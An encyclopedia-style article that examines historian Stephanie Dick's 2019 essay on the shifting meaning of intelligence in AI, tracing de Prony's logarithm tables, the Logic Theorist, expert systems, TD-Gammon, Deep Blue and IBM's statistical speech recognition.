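# Stephanie Dick's 2019 essay "Artificial Intelligence" and the changing meaning of intelligence

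## What the essay argues, and how it has been used

*Artificial Intelligence* is a short essay by Stephanie Dick, a historian of mathematics and computing, about what people have meant by intelligence when they tried to build it into machines. Harvard Data Science Review published it on 1 July 2019, in its first issue. In artificial intelligence (AI), a field of computing, researchers try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. Dick argues that the meaning of intelligence has kept shifting over the field's history. She also argues that researchers first tried to reproduce human intelligence, a model she calls the human exemplar, but have since mostly stopped doing so.

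Dick is an assistant professor in the School of Communication at Simon Fraser University in Canada. According to an announcement of her talk for the Fields Institute's *Keyfitz Lecture in Mathematics and the Social Sciences*, she earned a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard, then held posts at the Harvard Society of Fellows and the University of Pennsylvania before moving to Simon Fraser. Her forthcoming book, *Making Up Minds*, is about postwar American projects to have computers prove theorems and verify proofs, and how those projects changed what it means to know or prove something. In the essay, Dick asks much the same kind of question about intelligence.

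The journal was new. Harvard University's *Harvard Data Science Review Launches* (2019) dates the launch to 2 July, a day after the date on the essay, and names Xiao-Li Meng as founder and first editor. The journal is open access and written for people who work with data. Dick and Christopher J. Phillips edit its column of short history articles, *Mining the Past*, which aims to explain to data scientists why their field developed as it did. This helps explain why the essay is short and relies so much on other historians' research. Dick is arranging known episodes into an argument for readers who mostly haven't come across them.

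### The argument in order

Dick starts with a plaque that Dartmouth College put up in 2006, during a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of a summer workshop. The plaque honours the workshop's organisers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. According to the plaque, the term "artificial intelligence" and the research discipline both date from that summer. It also carries the conjecture from the organisers' funding proposal that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it."

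Dick calls this the standard account. The four men applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for a grant in 1955, and the workshop met in 1956. In this account, the field that grew out of it was symbolic AI, which used programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules to reproduce human reasoning. The approach rests on the idea that thinking can be separated from the brain that does it. If reasoning consists of formal rules, then anything that can execute the rules can reason, whether it is made of neurons or circuits. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who attended the workshop, went further and proposed that minds and digital computers are "species of the same genus", since both take in symbols, transform them by rule and produce a solution or a decision. A researcher who accepts this and wants a chess program will try to work out the process a human player follows, write it down exactly, and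 have the machine run it.

Dick thinks the standard account gives the workshop too much credit. McCarthy himself remembered it as a disappointment, where stubborn people stuck to the ideas they had arrived with and there was no "real exchange of ideas". Symbolic AI also had rivals, each with its own view of what a machine would need to be intelligent. The builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules and facts elicited from human specialists, held that intelligence depends more on what experts know than on how they reason. Other researchers built neural networks, programs of connected units whose numerical weights change during training. These date from the 1940s and 1950s, and their first designers wanted to imitate the brain's synapses rather than the reasoning mind.

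Dick has continued to criticise the Dartmouth story. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which she co-wrote for a later collection of historical papers, calls it one of the field's "conventional origin myths", along with the story that Alan Turing invented AI in 1950. In an interview for Simon Fraser University's *What does the AI-enabled future look like?* (2025) she objected that such stories celebrate a few inventors and leave out industrialisation, the management sciences and a great deal of other people's labour.

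Dick begins the history of AI before Dartmouth, with arithmetic. Drawing on the historian Lorraine Daston, she recounts how Europeans once admired fast and complex calculation as a mark of genius, but by the mid-nineteenth century saw it as mechanical drudgery, suitable for the poorly paid "human computers" who did it by hand. She also observes that attempts to make machines intelligent tend to go along with attempts to make people more like machines. The sociologist Harry Collins makes the stronger claim that machines can appear intelligent only in activities where people have already disciplined themselves to behave mechanically. Dick takes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman the idea that AI is a "disclosing agent for assumptions about the human". When researchers pick a task for a machine to master, they reveal what they admire in people, and often whose work they think is worth replacing.

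Dick then turns to machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having someone write its rules. By 2019, it had taken over most of what the public knew as AI. She describes it as overwhelmingly about accurate prediction. A learning algorithm feeds a very large amount of data to a neural network and gets back a rule for predicting or classifying new cases, within a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. The rule doesn't have to resemble anything a person would do. Her example is game-playing programs that learn without imitating human experts, by playing only against themselves and tracking which moves tend to lead to a win. Machine learning still uses neural networks, but by Dick's account researchers had already stripped them of nearly all reference to real brains in the 1960s. She also finds it ironic that many theorists of machine learning would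 not describe their work as AI in the old sense, while companies and public institutions sell it under that name.

That picture of the field is a bit too uniform. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), which came out a month after the essay, complains that people equate AI with learning from large amounts of data. It lists other active lines of research, including learning from instruction, from demonstration and from a single example. It also adopts a definition of AI as a science that studies intelligence "by synthesizing intelligence", so at least some researchers still regarded intelligence itself as their subject, although the definition does not mention human beings. Dick does limit her description to the "most powerful and profitable" systems, and it was fair for those in 2019.

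Dick ends the essay with critics of the change. McCarthy complained in 1997 that Deep Blue, the chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, revealed nothing about human thought. The linguist Noam Chomsky objects to giving up explanation in exchange for predictive accuracy. Writers on bias, including Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil, have documented predictions that entrench existing inequalities. In Dick's view, these complaints all arise because a model can predict that something is the case without explaining why. She concludes that there "isn't a straightforward narrative" of AI since the 1950s, but that in one important arc the human exemplar "has largely been displaced from the field", along with certain ideas about what people are supposed to know and do with intelligent machines.

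### Who has used it, and for what

The essay's Creative Commons licence lets anyone republish it with credit, and in April 2023 a group of artists reprinted it in full, among games, poems and interviews, in the online exhibition *Sun Thinking*. The exhibition ran on Solar Protocol, a network of small solar-powered web servers that sends out each page from whichever server is getting the most sun. The artists wanted to know whether the environment could take over some of the decisions that people normally program into machines. In *Curatorial Statement*, Brain, Nathanson and Piantella write that works in the show reveal that what counts as intelligence "has never been fixed", and that it is "therefore open for reconsideration". The curators draw that conclusion themselves. Dick's history can show that people have changed their minds about intelligence before, but she doesn't discuss whether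 sunlight steering a computer network counts as intelligence.

Teachers use the essay more conventionally. Danilo Freire's data science course (*Lectures*, 2026) lists it first among the readings for the second class, "A brief history of AI and the recent shift", held on 21 January 2026. The accompanying note describes it as a brief history "written for a general audience". Most of the other readings for that class explain how current systems work, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The essay therefore gives students a historical introduction to a technical course, which is roughly what the journal column was for.

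When the historian Thomas Haigh taught *A Short History of Artificial Intelligence* at the Technical University of Vienna in 2024, mostly to doctoral students in computer science, he assigned Dick's 2015 article "Of Models and Machines", from the history of science journal *Isis*, but not her 2019 essay. The article went with the class on the General Problem Solver, a symbolic program of the 1950s. Haigh's book in progress has the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, and the titles of his classes include "The Birth of a Brand" and "Machine Learning Becomes the Hot New Brand". His focus on the brand is close to a point Dick makes only in passing, that the name stuck while the methods and goals under it changed.

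No historian or AI researcher appears to have published a sustained reply to the essay, for or against, so objections to it have to come from its own evidence and from related work.

### How strong is the claim?

The exhibition's one-line description of the essay is that AI has always had "an ever changing definition of intelligence". That's a reasonable blurb, but a reader could take it to mean any of the following, and each is harder to establish than the one before it:

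1. Different groups of researchers picked out different behaviours or abilities as the core of intelligence.
2. The meaning of intelligence changed over time.
3. Researchers changed the meaning to fit what their machines could do.

Dick holds that research groups disagreed, and the rivalry between symbolic AI, expert systems and neural networks is good evidence that they did. But disagreement among people working in the same decades does not by itself show that the meaning of intelligence changed, since they could have disagreed in the same way for seventy years.

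Dick also holds that the meaning of intelligence changed, writing that "what counts as intelligence is a moving target." Her evidence for this is uneven. The history of calculation is direct evidence, because it concerns how people ranked a mental ability and whom they thought clever for having it. The history of AI is less direct evidence. Dick observes that researchers used to want to reproduce human thinking and now want performance by any means, and she infers that the idea of intelligence must have changed too. But a field can change its goal without changing what a word means. If an astronomer switches from studying planets to studying stars, "planet" still means what it did. McCarthy's complaint about Deep Blue fits that reading fairly well, since he kept the old meaning of intelligence and accused his colleagues of having lost interest in it. Showing that the meaning changed would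 require finding people who came to apply the word "intelligent" differently, and the essay's best candidates are the companies and institutions that market prediction as AI.

The 2019 roadmap also uses this metaphor, but in a different sense. It calls AI "a moving target" because a program labelled AI today may lose that label when more sophisticated programs come along. This is a remark about which software people call AI, and that could change even if intelligence itself stayed the same.

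Dick's essay only partly supports the idea that researchers adjusted the meaning of intelligence to suit their machines, though a hurried reader will probably take that away. The best support is her remark that expert-systems researchers changed their theory of intelligence partly because symbolic programs had kept disappointing people. In that case, the failure of machines led researchers to revise their account of the mind. In her account of calculation, the change in meaning came before the machines. People who were not AI researchers demoted arithmetic to mechanical work, which made it ripe for machines.

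The 2019 essay also does not set out how machines' abilities change the meaning of "intelligence", which could happen in two opposite ways. One is the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the usual example of chess. Skill at the game was considered a good measure of intelligence until chess engines beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves and replies, after which people largely abandoned the test. Alternatively, researchers and companies may redefine intelligence as whatever their machines are good at. Dick, Chun and Canute have this in mind in *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* when they write of a "shrinking definition of intelligence".

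Dick asks what people have called intelligent and why. She takes no position in the essay on whether any machine has a mind, in the sense of thoughts, understanding or experience. She reports Collins's view that machines only appear intelligent under certain conditions, but she uses it to make a point about disciplined workers and doesn't say what would make a machine actually intelligent. People who believe that machines will one day think and people who believe they never will could both accept everything in the essay.

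Examining the historical episodes can settle more than examining the essay's wording. Three matter most here: the demotion of human calculation, the move from symbolic programs to learning from data, and the public arrival, after Dick wrote, of large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text). For each, we need to ask whether the meaning of intelligence changed or only the work people were doing, who changed the meaning, and whether they did so because of what machines could do. The order of events matters a lot for the last question, because a machine's performance can hardly have changed anyone's mind before the machine was built.

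## How calculation stopped counting as intelligence

The oldest example in Dick's essay is arithmetic, which went from being a sign of genius to being drudgery. She takes it from Lorraine Daston's 1994 article "Enlightenment Calculations". People had celebrated mathematicians such as Carl Friedrich Gauss and Pierre-Simon Laplace for their "lightning arithmetic". By the middle of the nineteenth century, Daston wrote, calculation was drifting away from intelligence and towards "something very like its opposite". Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017) continues the history into the twentieth century and fits the essay's chronology somewhat less neatly.

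### A factory for logarithms

Both versions center on a set of mathematical tables. The French revolutionary government wanted tables to go with its new decimal measures, and in 1791 the engineer Gaspard de Prony took on the job. Much of the work was computing logarithms, some 200,000 of them, to at least fourteen decimal places. With a logarithm table, an astronomer or navigator can multiply two long numbers by adding their logarithms and looking up the answer.

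De Prony worked out that he wouldn't live long enough to finish calculating the logarithms, even with three or four able colleagues. According to a French pamphlet quoted in Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he was outside a bookshop, worrying about the problem, when he noticed a copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. He opened it at random to the first chapter, where Smith describes how a pin factory divides the making of a pin among many workers. He decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

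Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early computing machines, describes how de Prony divided the work:

- Five or six of the leading mathematicians in France chose the formulas that would be easiest for many people to work through at once. They did almost none of the arithmetic.
- Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers, handed these out, and checked the finished work by methods that saved them from repeating it.
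- Between sixty and eighty calculators added and subtracted. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic.

The calculators did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day, all in duplicate to catch errors, and filled seventeen large volumes by hand. In an interview with Gross (2020), *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, Daston repeats the legend that many of them were cooks and hairdressers whose aristocratic employers had fled or been guillotined.

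People who can only add and subtract can still produce such a table, thanks to the method of differences. Babbage explains it with square numbers:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

A first difference is the gap between a square and the one before it, and a second difference is the gap between two neighbouring first differences. For squares the second difference is always 2, so a person can extend the table using only addition. The first difference between 9 and 16 is 7, so the next is 7 + 2 = 9, and the square after 16 is 16 + 9 = 25. The one after that is 25 + (9 + 2) = 36, and so on. The method works because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which goes up by 2 every time n goes up by 1.

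Cubes need three levels of difference, fourth powers need four, and so on. The differences between logarithms are never exactly constant at any level, but they come close over a short stretch of the table. For example, the two second differences for the logarithms of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 are both −0.000000433 to nine decimal places. A table to fourteen places needs more levels, and it needs fresh starting values before small errors build up. Planning this work took mathematical skill, but the calculators only had to add columns of numbers.

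### From clerks to machines

Nobody on the project used anything more complicated than a quill pen, yet Daston recounts that de Prony called the methods "purely mechanical" and marvelled that the sheets with the fewest mistakes came from the least intelligent workers, who had "an automatic existence, so to speak." Babbage concluded that if the bottom group's work "may almost be termed mechanical", a real machine could do it, and he was building one, the Difference Engine.

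To persuade readers that this was possible, Babbage asks them to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, with their hands set to 1, 3 and 2. Each clock strikes the number its hand points to. Every stroke of B moves A's hand on by one, and every stroke of C does the same to B's. So A strikes 1, then B strikes 3 and moves A to 4, then C strikes 2 and moves B to 5. On the next two rounds A strikes 4 and then 9, continuing the sequence of squares. Nobody would say the clocks understand squares, and a reader might well conclude that the calculators hadn't needed to understand logarithms either.

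De Prony's workshop was an extreme case, though. When seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin became a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night on printed forms that split each calculation into steps. But he also took his turn observing the sky, and he later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. In the United States, the computers who prepared the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for sailors, worked more or less when and where they liked. One of them, the philosopher Chauncey Wright, did a year's calculations in two or three months.

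Over the century, employers increasingly hired women because they could pay them less. Daston told Gross that astronomers at Oxford and Harvard recruited some of the first women college graduates to calculate at half men's pay, and that by the late nineteenth century the Paris Observatory's calculating bureau was entirely female. Dick writes that calculation became the domain of "unskilled laborers and of women", which could mislead, because a college graduate was hardly less skilled than the schoolboy she replaced. Her low pay reflected what employers thought they could pay a woman, and is poor evidence of how much intelligence the work required.

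Calculating machines took much longer to come into use. Babbage never completed his engines. In 1820 the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented the Arithmometer, the first calculating machine robust enough to sell successfully, but according to Daston, customers bought only 500 between 1821 and 1865. By 1910 there were about 18,000 in use, mostly outside science. A 1933 survey found that scientists still calculated mainly in their heads and with pen, paper and printed tables.

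Machines reached the British *Nautical Almanac* around 1930 and increased the division of labour there. Previously the superintendent could tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive finished copy four or five months later. With machines, the job took six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The operators were unmarried women, since the civil service refused to hire married ones. The savings weren't immediate. In 1928 the superintendent estimated that computing the Moon's positions with a leased punched-card machine would cost £607, against £500 a year by the old methods, although he later reported that the new methods were at least 20% cheaper overall.

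### Do machines need mechanical people?

Dick uses calculation to illustrate Harry Collins's thesis that machines appear intelligent only where people already behave like machines. De Prony's workshop fits the thesis well, because people had reduced the work to two operations in a fixed order before Babbage designed any machine. Some admirers of factories wanted this discipline for its own sake. Andrew Ure, quoted in the talk abstract *Manufacturing the Human*, wanted workers to identify with "the unvarying regularity of the complex automaton".

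But even the human calculators were less machine-like than this suggests. They had to concentrate to avoid mistakes, whereas a factory worker could let his mind wander while his hands carried on. Daston reports that even a French railway manager obsessed with efficiency thought punched-card operators could work at most six and a half hours a day, for fourteen consecutive days a month. The machines also departed from human routines. One of them multiplied by treating numbers as sums of powers of ten (234 as 2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 4) rather than by repeated addition.

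The weakest part of Collins's thesis is the claim that machines can succeed only where people already think mechanically. One of Dick's examples is a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, although human players had not first turned their play into a routine. Someone defending Collins could answer that a board game is already a disciplined activity, with fixed rules and a clear winner. That seems right, but it makes the thesis more modest, because machines would then need a well-defined task and not necessarily people who think mechanically.

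Lucy Suchman's claim that AI reveals assumptions about humans is useful for considering which work Babbage did not try to mechanize. He proposed to replace the people who added but expected the mathematicians to keep finding better formulas, so he evidently located intelligence in planning a calculation. Daston thinks the middle group deserves more attention than it usually gets, since its members broke complex formulas into simple steps, much as programmers later did. But the choice of task also depends on what engineers can build. Babbage could design gears that added, and he had no idea how to build a machine that chose formulas, whatever he thought of the people who did either job. It would therefore be risky to infer his assumptions from the machine alone, but we know them because he wrote them down.

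### Which came first?

In this case people did change what they counted as intelligent. Stories about Gauss's childhood had treated his skill at arithmetic as an early sign of genius. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies, one of whom lost to the best of four department-store cashiers at multiplying small numbers, and attributed their skill to exceptional memory and attention. Part of the explanation is probably that Binet's generation had learned that fast arithmetic is a poor sign of mathematical talent, which doesn't require a new meaning of "intelligent". But that doesn't explain why people thought calculation was mindless when it demanded unbroken concentration, which psychologists at the time considered the highest expression of consciousness. The low rank of the people who did calculations seems to have mattered more than the concentration the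 work required.

Managers, political economists and psychologists changed the meaning of intelligence long before there were AI researchers. They could build on older prejudices. Daston told Gross that "mechanical" had been a derogatory word since the Middle Ages, and that the Marquis de Condorcet, a leader in the early French Revolution, advised against learning multiplication tables by rote because it was merely mechanical.

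In the 1999 essay *OK Computer*, Schaffer (2007) follows Daston's original argument that the low status of the people who calculated separated calculation from intelligence, and that this separation made calculation seem feasible to mechanise. This reverses the causal order in the claim that people redefine intelligence to fit what machines can do.

The dates mostly support this. De Prony divided up the work of calculation in the 1790s, about thirty years before Babbage proposed in 1822 to replace the human calculators with machinery. Calculating machines did exist well before calculation lost its prestige. Blaise Pascal was trying to sell one in the 1640s, but it was so unreliable that he suggested checking its results by hand. The historian Peter Dear adds that Pascal considered mechanical reasoning a contradiction in terms.

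The remarks about automatic workers that Daston quotes come from a notice de Prony published in 1824, after Babbage had made his proposal. Babbage also had an engine to promote, which gave him a reason to describe its human competitors as mechanical. The division of labour clearly came before the machines, but these quotations can't establish that the contempt did. The success of machines can't explain the contempt either, because they had achieved very little by 1824.

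In the AI effect, a machine first succeeds at a task, such as chess, and the task then loses its standing. Something very similar later happened to calculation. Daston told Gross that after about 1870 calculation was mechanical "in a double sense", because it now involved machines and because employers considered the workers mechanical too. In the lecture she says that the spread of reliable machines lowered calculation's intellectual standing further, and that by the 1920s people associated accuracy with automation rather than with a careful human mind. They concluded that calculation took no intelligence rather than that the machines had any. She dates the whole demotion to roughly 1800–1970, a much longer period than Dick's essay implies. Dick's order of events is therefore right for the beginning of this period, and the AI effect explains much of the rest.

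A few people did conclude that the machines could think. In 1833 Lady Byron went with her daughter, Ada Lovelace, to see Babbage's "thinking machine (for such it seems)", as Schaffer recounts. Babbage himself wrote that "the engine knows" what to do next, though he admitted this was figurative. Luigi Menabrea, who published an account of Babbage's later Analytical Engine, insisted that it was "not a thinking being". By 1950 even Alan Turing, who argued that machines could be intelligent, thought intelligent behaviour meant departing slightly from the "completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation".

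## From imitating human reasoning to learning from data

By the 1950s, quick arithmetic was no longer much of a sign of intelligence, so researchers who wanted to build an intelligent machine had to decide what else intelligence involved. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, left this fairly open. Their seven topics included how to get computers to use language, how to measure the work a calculation takes, and whether creativity needs some randomness. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is close to what symbolic AI became. But their third topic was "Neuron Nets". Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells, and Rochester had simulated such networks to test theories about the brain. The proposal therefore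 included both of the approaches that later competed to define AI.

### Reasoning as symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's idea that minds and computers are the same kind of thing is easiest to see in the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It proved theorems in elementary logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon argue that a program can itself be an explanation of behaviour. If a sequence of simple operations on symbols produces what a person does, the sequence is a theory of how the person does it, whatever the brain is made of.

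One of their examples is a proof of "p implies p", where p can be any statement (if it is raining, it is raining). The program first looks for a known theorem that it can turn into this one by substituting one expression for another, and finds none. Next it works backwards. If it knows that "A implies p implies p" for some A, then proving A would be enough. That leads it to try to prove p on its own, which is hopeless because p might be false. Finally it tries to link two known statements in a chain:

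1. p implies (p or p). The program has already proved this.
2. (p or p) implies p. This is an axiom.
3. Therefore p implies p.

The rules of logic determine only which steps are allowed, and there are too many allowed steps to try them all. Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that their program found in minutes. Their program used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try, and they thought people did too. On this view, being intelligent largely means searching selectively.

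The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the classic logic text by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. When the researchers erased the theorems it had already proved, it failed to prove a theorem that had previously taken it ten seconds. When they gave it one useful theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People also benefit from hints and from doing problems in a sensible order, but so would almost any program that reuses its own results. In *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as of 1970, Simon and Newell concede that the claim to have explained human thinking "rested on slender evidence". By then their strategy was to compare programs with detailed records of people solving the same problems, and to keep out abilities that people lack, such as very fast arithmetic.

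Newell and Simon had two reasons to imitate human reasoning. They wanted to explain human thought, but they had originally built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, and they were convinced that no other approach would work. Researchers who imitated people for this second reason could stop once another approach worked.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves its stated ends when its surroundings are varied, difficult and complex, not by whether it thinks the way people do. They then propose, as a hypothesis that experiments could refute, that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. They use the term "physical symbol system" for a machine that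 stores symbols, builds them into larger expressions and transforms those expressions. Many machine learning researchers could accept this definition of intelligence while rejecting the hypothesis.

### Asking the experts

The builders of expert systems kept the symbols and rules but thought Newell and Simon were wrong about where intelligence comes from. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He argues this partly on the grounds that even human beings, the best general problem-solvers we know of, are weak outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

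His favourite example was DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. On one difficult problem, its knowledge of a single instrument left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the team added measurements from a second instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the right structure remained. The result is striking, although the program had gained new data as well as new knowledge.

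Experts could not simply write down what they knew, because much of it was guesswork and habit that they had never put into words. Feigenbaum's answer was the knowledge engineer, who works through many specific cases with an expert. For PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, engineers and a specialist extracted 55 rules from 100 cases. They then ran the rules on more cases and fixed the rules that led to wrong diagnoses. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a near miss on severity counted as agreement.

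A rule from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, runs roughly as follows:

> IF the culture came from the blood, and the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped, and the patient's defences are weakened,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN works backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the organism is rod-shaped, for example, it looks for another rule that would determine this, or asks the doctor. Each rule has a number for how confident the expert is in it, and MYCIN combines these numbers along the chain of rules. A doctor who wonders why the program is asking for something can type "why" to see the rule it is trying to apply.

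Here there is good evidence that AI researchers changed their minds about intelligence. Feigenbaum recalls that in 1967 the standard response to DENDRAL was to say that it sounded like good chemistry and ask what it had to do with AI. Ten years later, he quoted Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert, AI researchers at MIT, as saying that the fundamental problem of understanding intelligence was how to represent large amounts of knowledge. The performance of machines was a large part of the reason for the change, since general-purpose programs had been too weak and specialised ones did well. Feigenbaum was promoting his own approach, so he may have exaggerated how many colleagues had come to agree with him, but he can hardly have invented the earlier resistance.

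His account also complicates Dick's chronology. He writes that AI had always included researchers who wanted to build intelligent artefacts and others who wanted to model human thought, and that by 1977 the first group was "by far the larger". So most of the field had already stopped trying to reproduce the human mind when its best-known programs still consisted of rules taken from human experts.

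Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned that the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had encouraged unrealistic hopes. Extracting knowledge from experts was also slow. Feigenbaum called it the bottleneck, and his group had responded with META-DENDRAL, which inferred chemical rules from measurements of known molecules. For one family of molecules, it found rules that chemists had not yet fully worked out. So even some builders of expert systems had turned to learning rules from data.

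### Networks that stopped being brains

A neural network stores numerical weights rather than rules of this kind. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and squashes the total into a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, before passing it on. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is close to what the trainer wants. The first designers meant the units to stand for brain cells and the weights for synapses, but the procedure does not depend on that. Dick writes that nearly all reference to the brain was lost in the 1960s. That date is too early for some researchers, such as the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who were still using networks to model human learning and memory in the 1980s.

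Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher, treated his neural network as a tool. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes it as a generic way to approximate a mathematical function, in this case one that takes a backgammon position and estimates who will win. Backgammon has over 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to store in a table. The dice also make it hard to look far ahead, since each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each. Instead of using these methods, programmers had usually tried to copy the judgement of experts.

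TD-Gammon learned by playing both sides of the game. Let V(s) be its estimate of White's chance of winning from position s, and let s′ be the next position in the game. In simplified form, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small number that controls how much each new estimate counts. Suppose the program rates a position at 0.50 and the next one at 0.60, and α is 0.1. The new value of the first position is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51. At the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of a further estimate. If White wins from a position rated 0.70, the rating rises to 0.70 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.73. The next time play reaches that position, the one before it gets a better target too. Over many games, information about who wins spreads back from the final positions towards the opening.

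The real program also tracked double-stakes wins and corrected its estimates of earlier positions in the same game by smaller amounts. It adjusted the network's weights rather than a table of positions, so each correction also affected similar positions. At first the weights were random, and the program played so badly that a game could last thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned basic tactics.

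Dick cites this research as an example of programs that play well without human-inspired heuristics, but only one version fits that description. That version received only the positions of the pieces. After 200,000 games, it played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had trained on expert games. To improve it further, Tesauro added features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon to encode expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade. The combined program finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games, and Robertie thought it had found some strategies that improved on human play.

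Tesauro had a good reason not to rely entirely on experts. Over the previous twenty years, backgammon players had abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously, and a program that copied them would have copied their mistakes. But he still used human knowledge when it helped, so the break with the human exemplar was less complete than Dick suggests.

### Deep Blue and the racing fruit flies

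Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied on search instead of learning. Such a program searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for it. If the opponent can answer a move by reaching a position worth +5 or one worth −2, the program scores the move −2. The scoring also drew on human expertise. According to the magazine Distillations, the rating system came from the chess grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

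On 11 May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). The AI effect appeared within days. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) noted how many people were "rushing to assure us" that the machine had no real intelligence. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

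McCarthy's complaint was more specific. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy (1997) writes in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as if the geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Early chess programs considered only promising moves, as people do. Around 1969 programmers had the computer examine every move instead, which worked better because the early programs sometimes rejected good ones. (McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did ignore some moves deep in its search.) Programmers also neglected the human habit of dividing the board into regions and thinking about each separately.

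Dick rightly presents McCarthy as wanting to recreate human intelligence, but he also thought harder problems would require these human methods. He predicted that programs for Go, which can have up to 361 moves in a position, would stay weak until someone taught them to divide up the board. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It used neural networks to select promising moves, so McCarthy was right that a Go program couldn't examine everything. But nobody had programmed it to divide the board into regions, and it learned which moves were promising from data and self-play.

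### A hundred million words

Speech recognition researchers made the same move earlier and on a larger scale. In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Xiaochang Li traces the turn to data to a group at IBM in the 1970s. Most researchers were then trying to give computers formal representations of linguistic knowledge. The IBM group instead used statistics to predict which sequence of words was most likely to have produced a recording.

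Suppose a recording fits "the court adjourned" and "the caught adjourned" equally well. A linguist could write a grammatical rule to exclude the second. A statistical program needs only a large sample of text in which "the court" is much more common than "the caught". More generally, it looks for the words that maximise

P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The first term is how probable the sounds are if the speaker said those words, and the second is how probable the words are regardless of the sounds.

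Estimating the second term takes a lot of text, and in the 1970s very little existed in digital form. IBM had some because of a US government antitrust case against it that ran from 1969 to 1982. During the case, the company had a warehouse full of keypunch operators type up more than 100,000 pages of testimony for its lawyers. The researchers reused this material to build a corpus of around 100 million words. They also told Li that they had access to more computing power than anyone else. These circumstances help explain why the field changed, because statistical methods could beat hand-written rules only once somebody had enough text and a fast enough computer.

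Li sees the IBM work as "a fundamental reimagining of the relation between human and machine intelligence." The group's director, Fred Jelinek, said in 1987 that a machine that has to fly does so as an aeroplane does, not by flapping its wings. But aeroplanes and birds fly in the same sense of the word, so his comparison, taken literally, implies that researchers had found a new way to achieve the old goal and that the meaning of the goal had not changed.

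### Prediction without explanation

Noam Chomsky's complaint about giving up explanation for predictive accuracy resembles a point that Simon and Newell had made about their own programs. They wrote that we don't understand a conjuring trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied to Chomsky in a 2011 essay, "On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning". He argued that describing the facts accurately is a legitimate part of science, and that language is too irregular and variable for a small set of exact rules to capture. He also pointed out that statistical methods had come to dominate practical uses such as search and translation.

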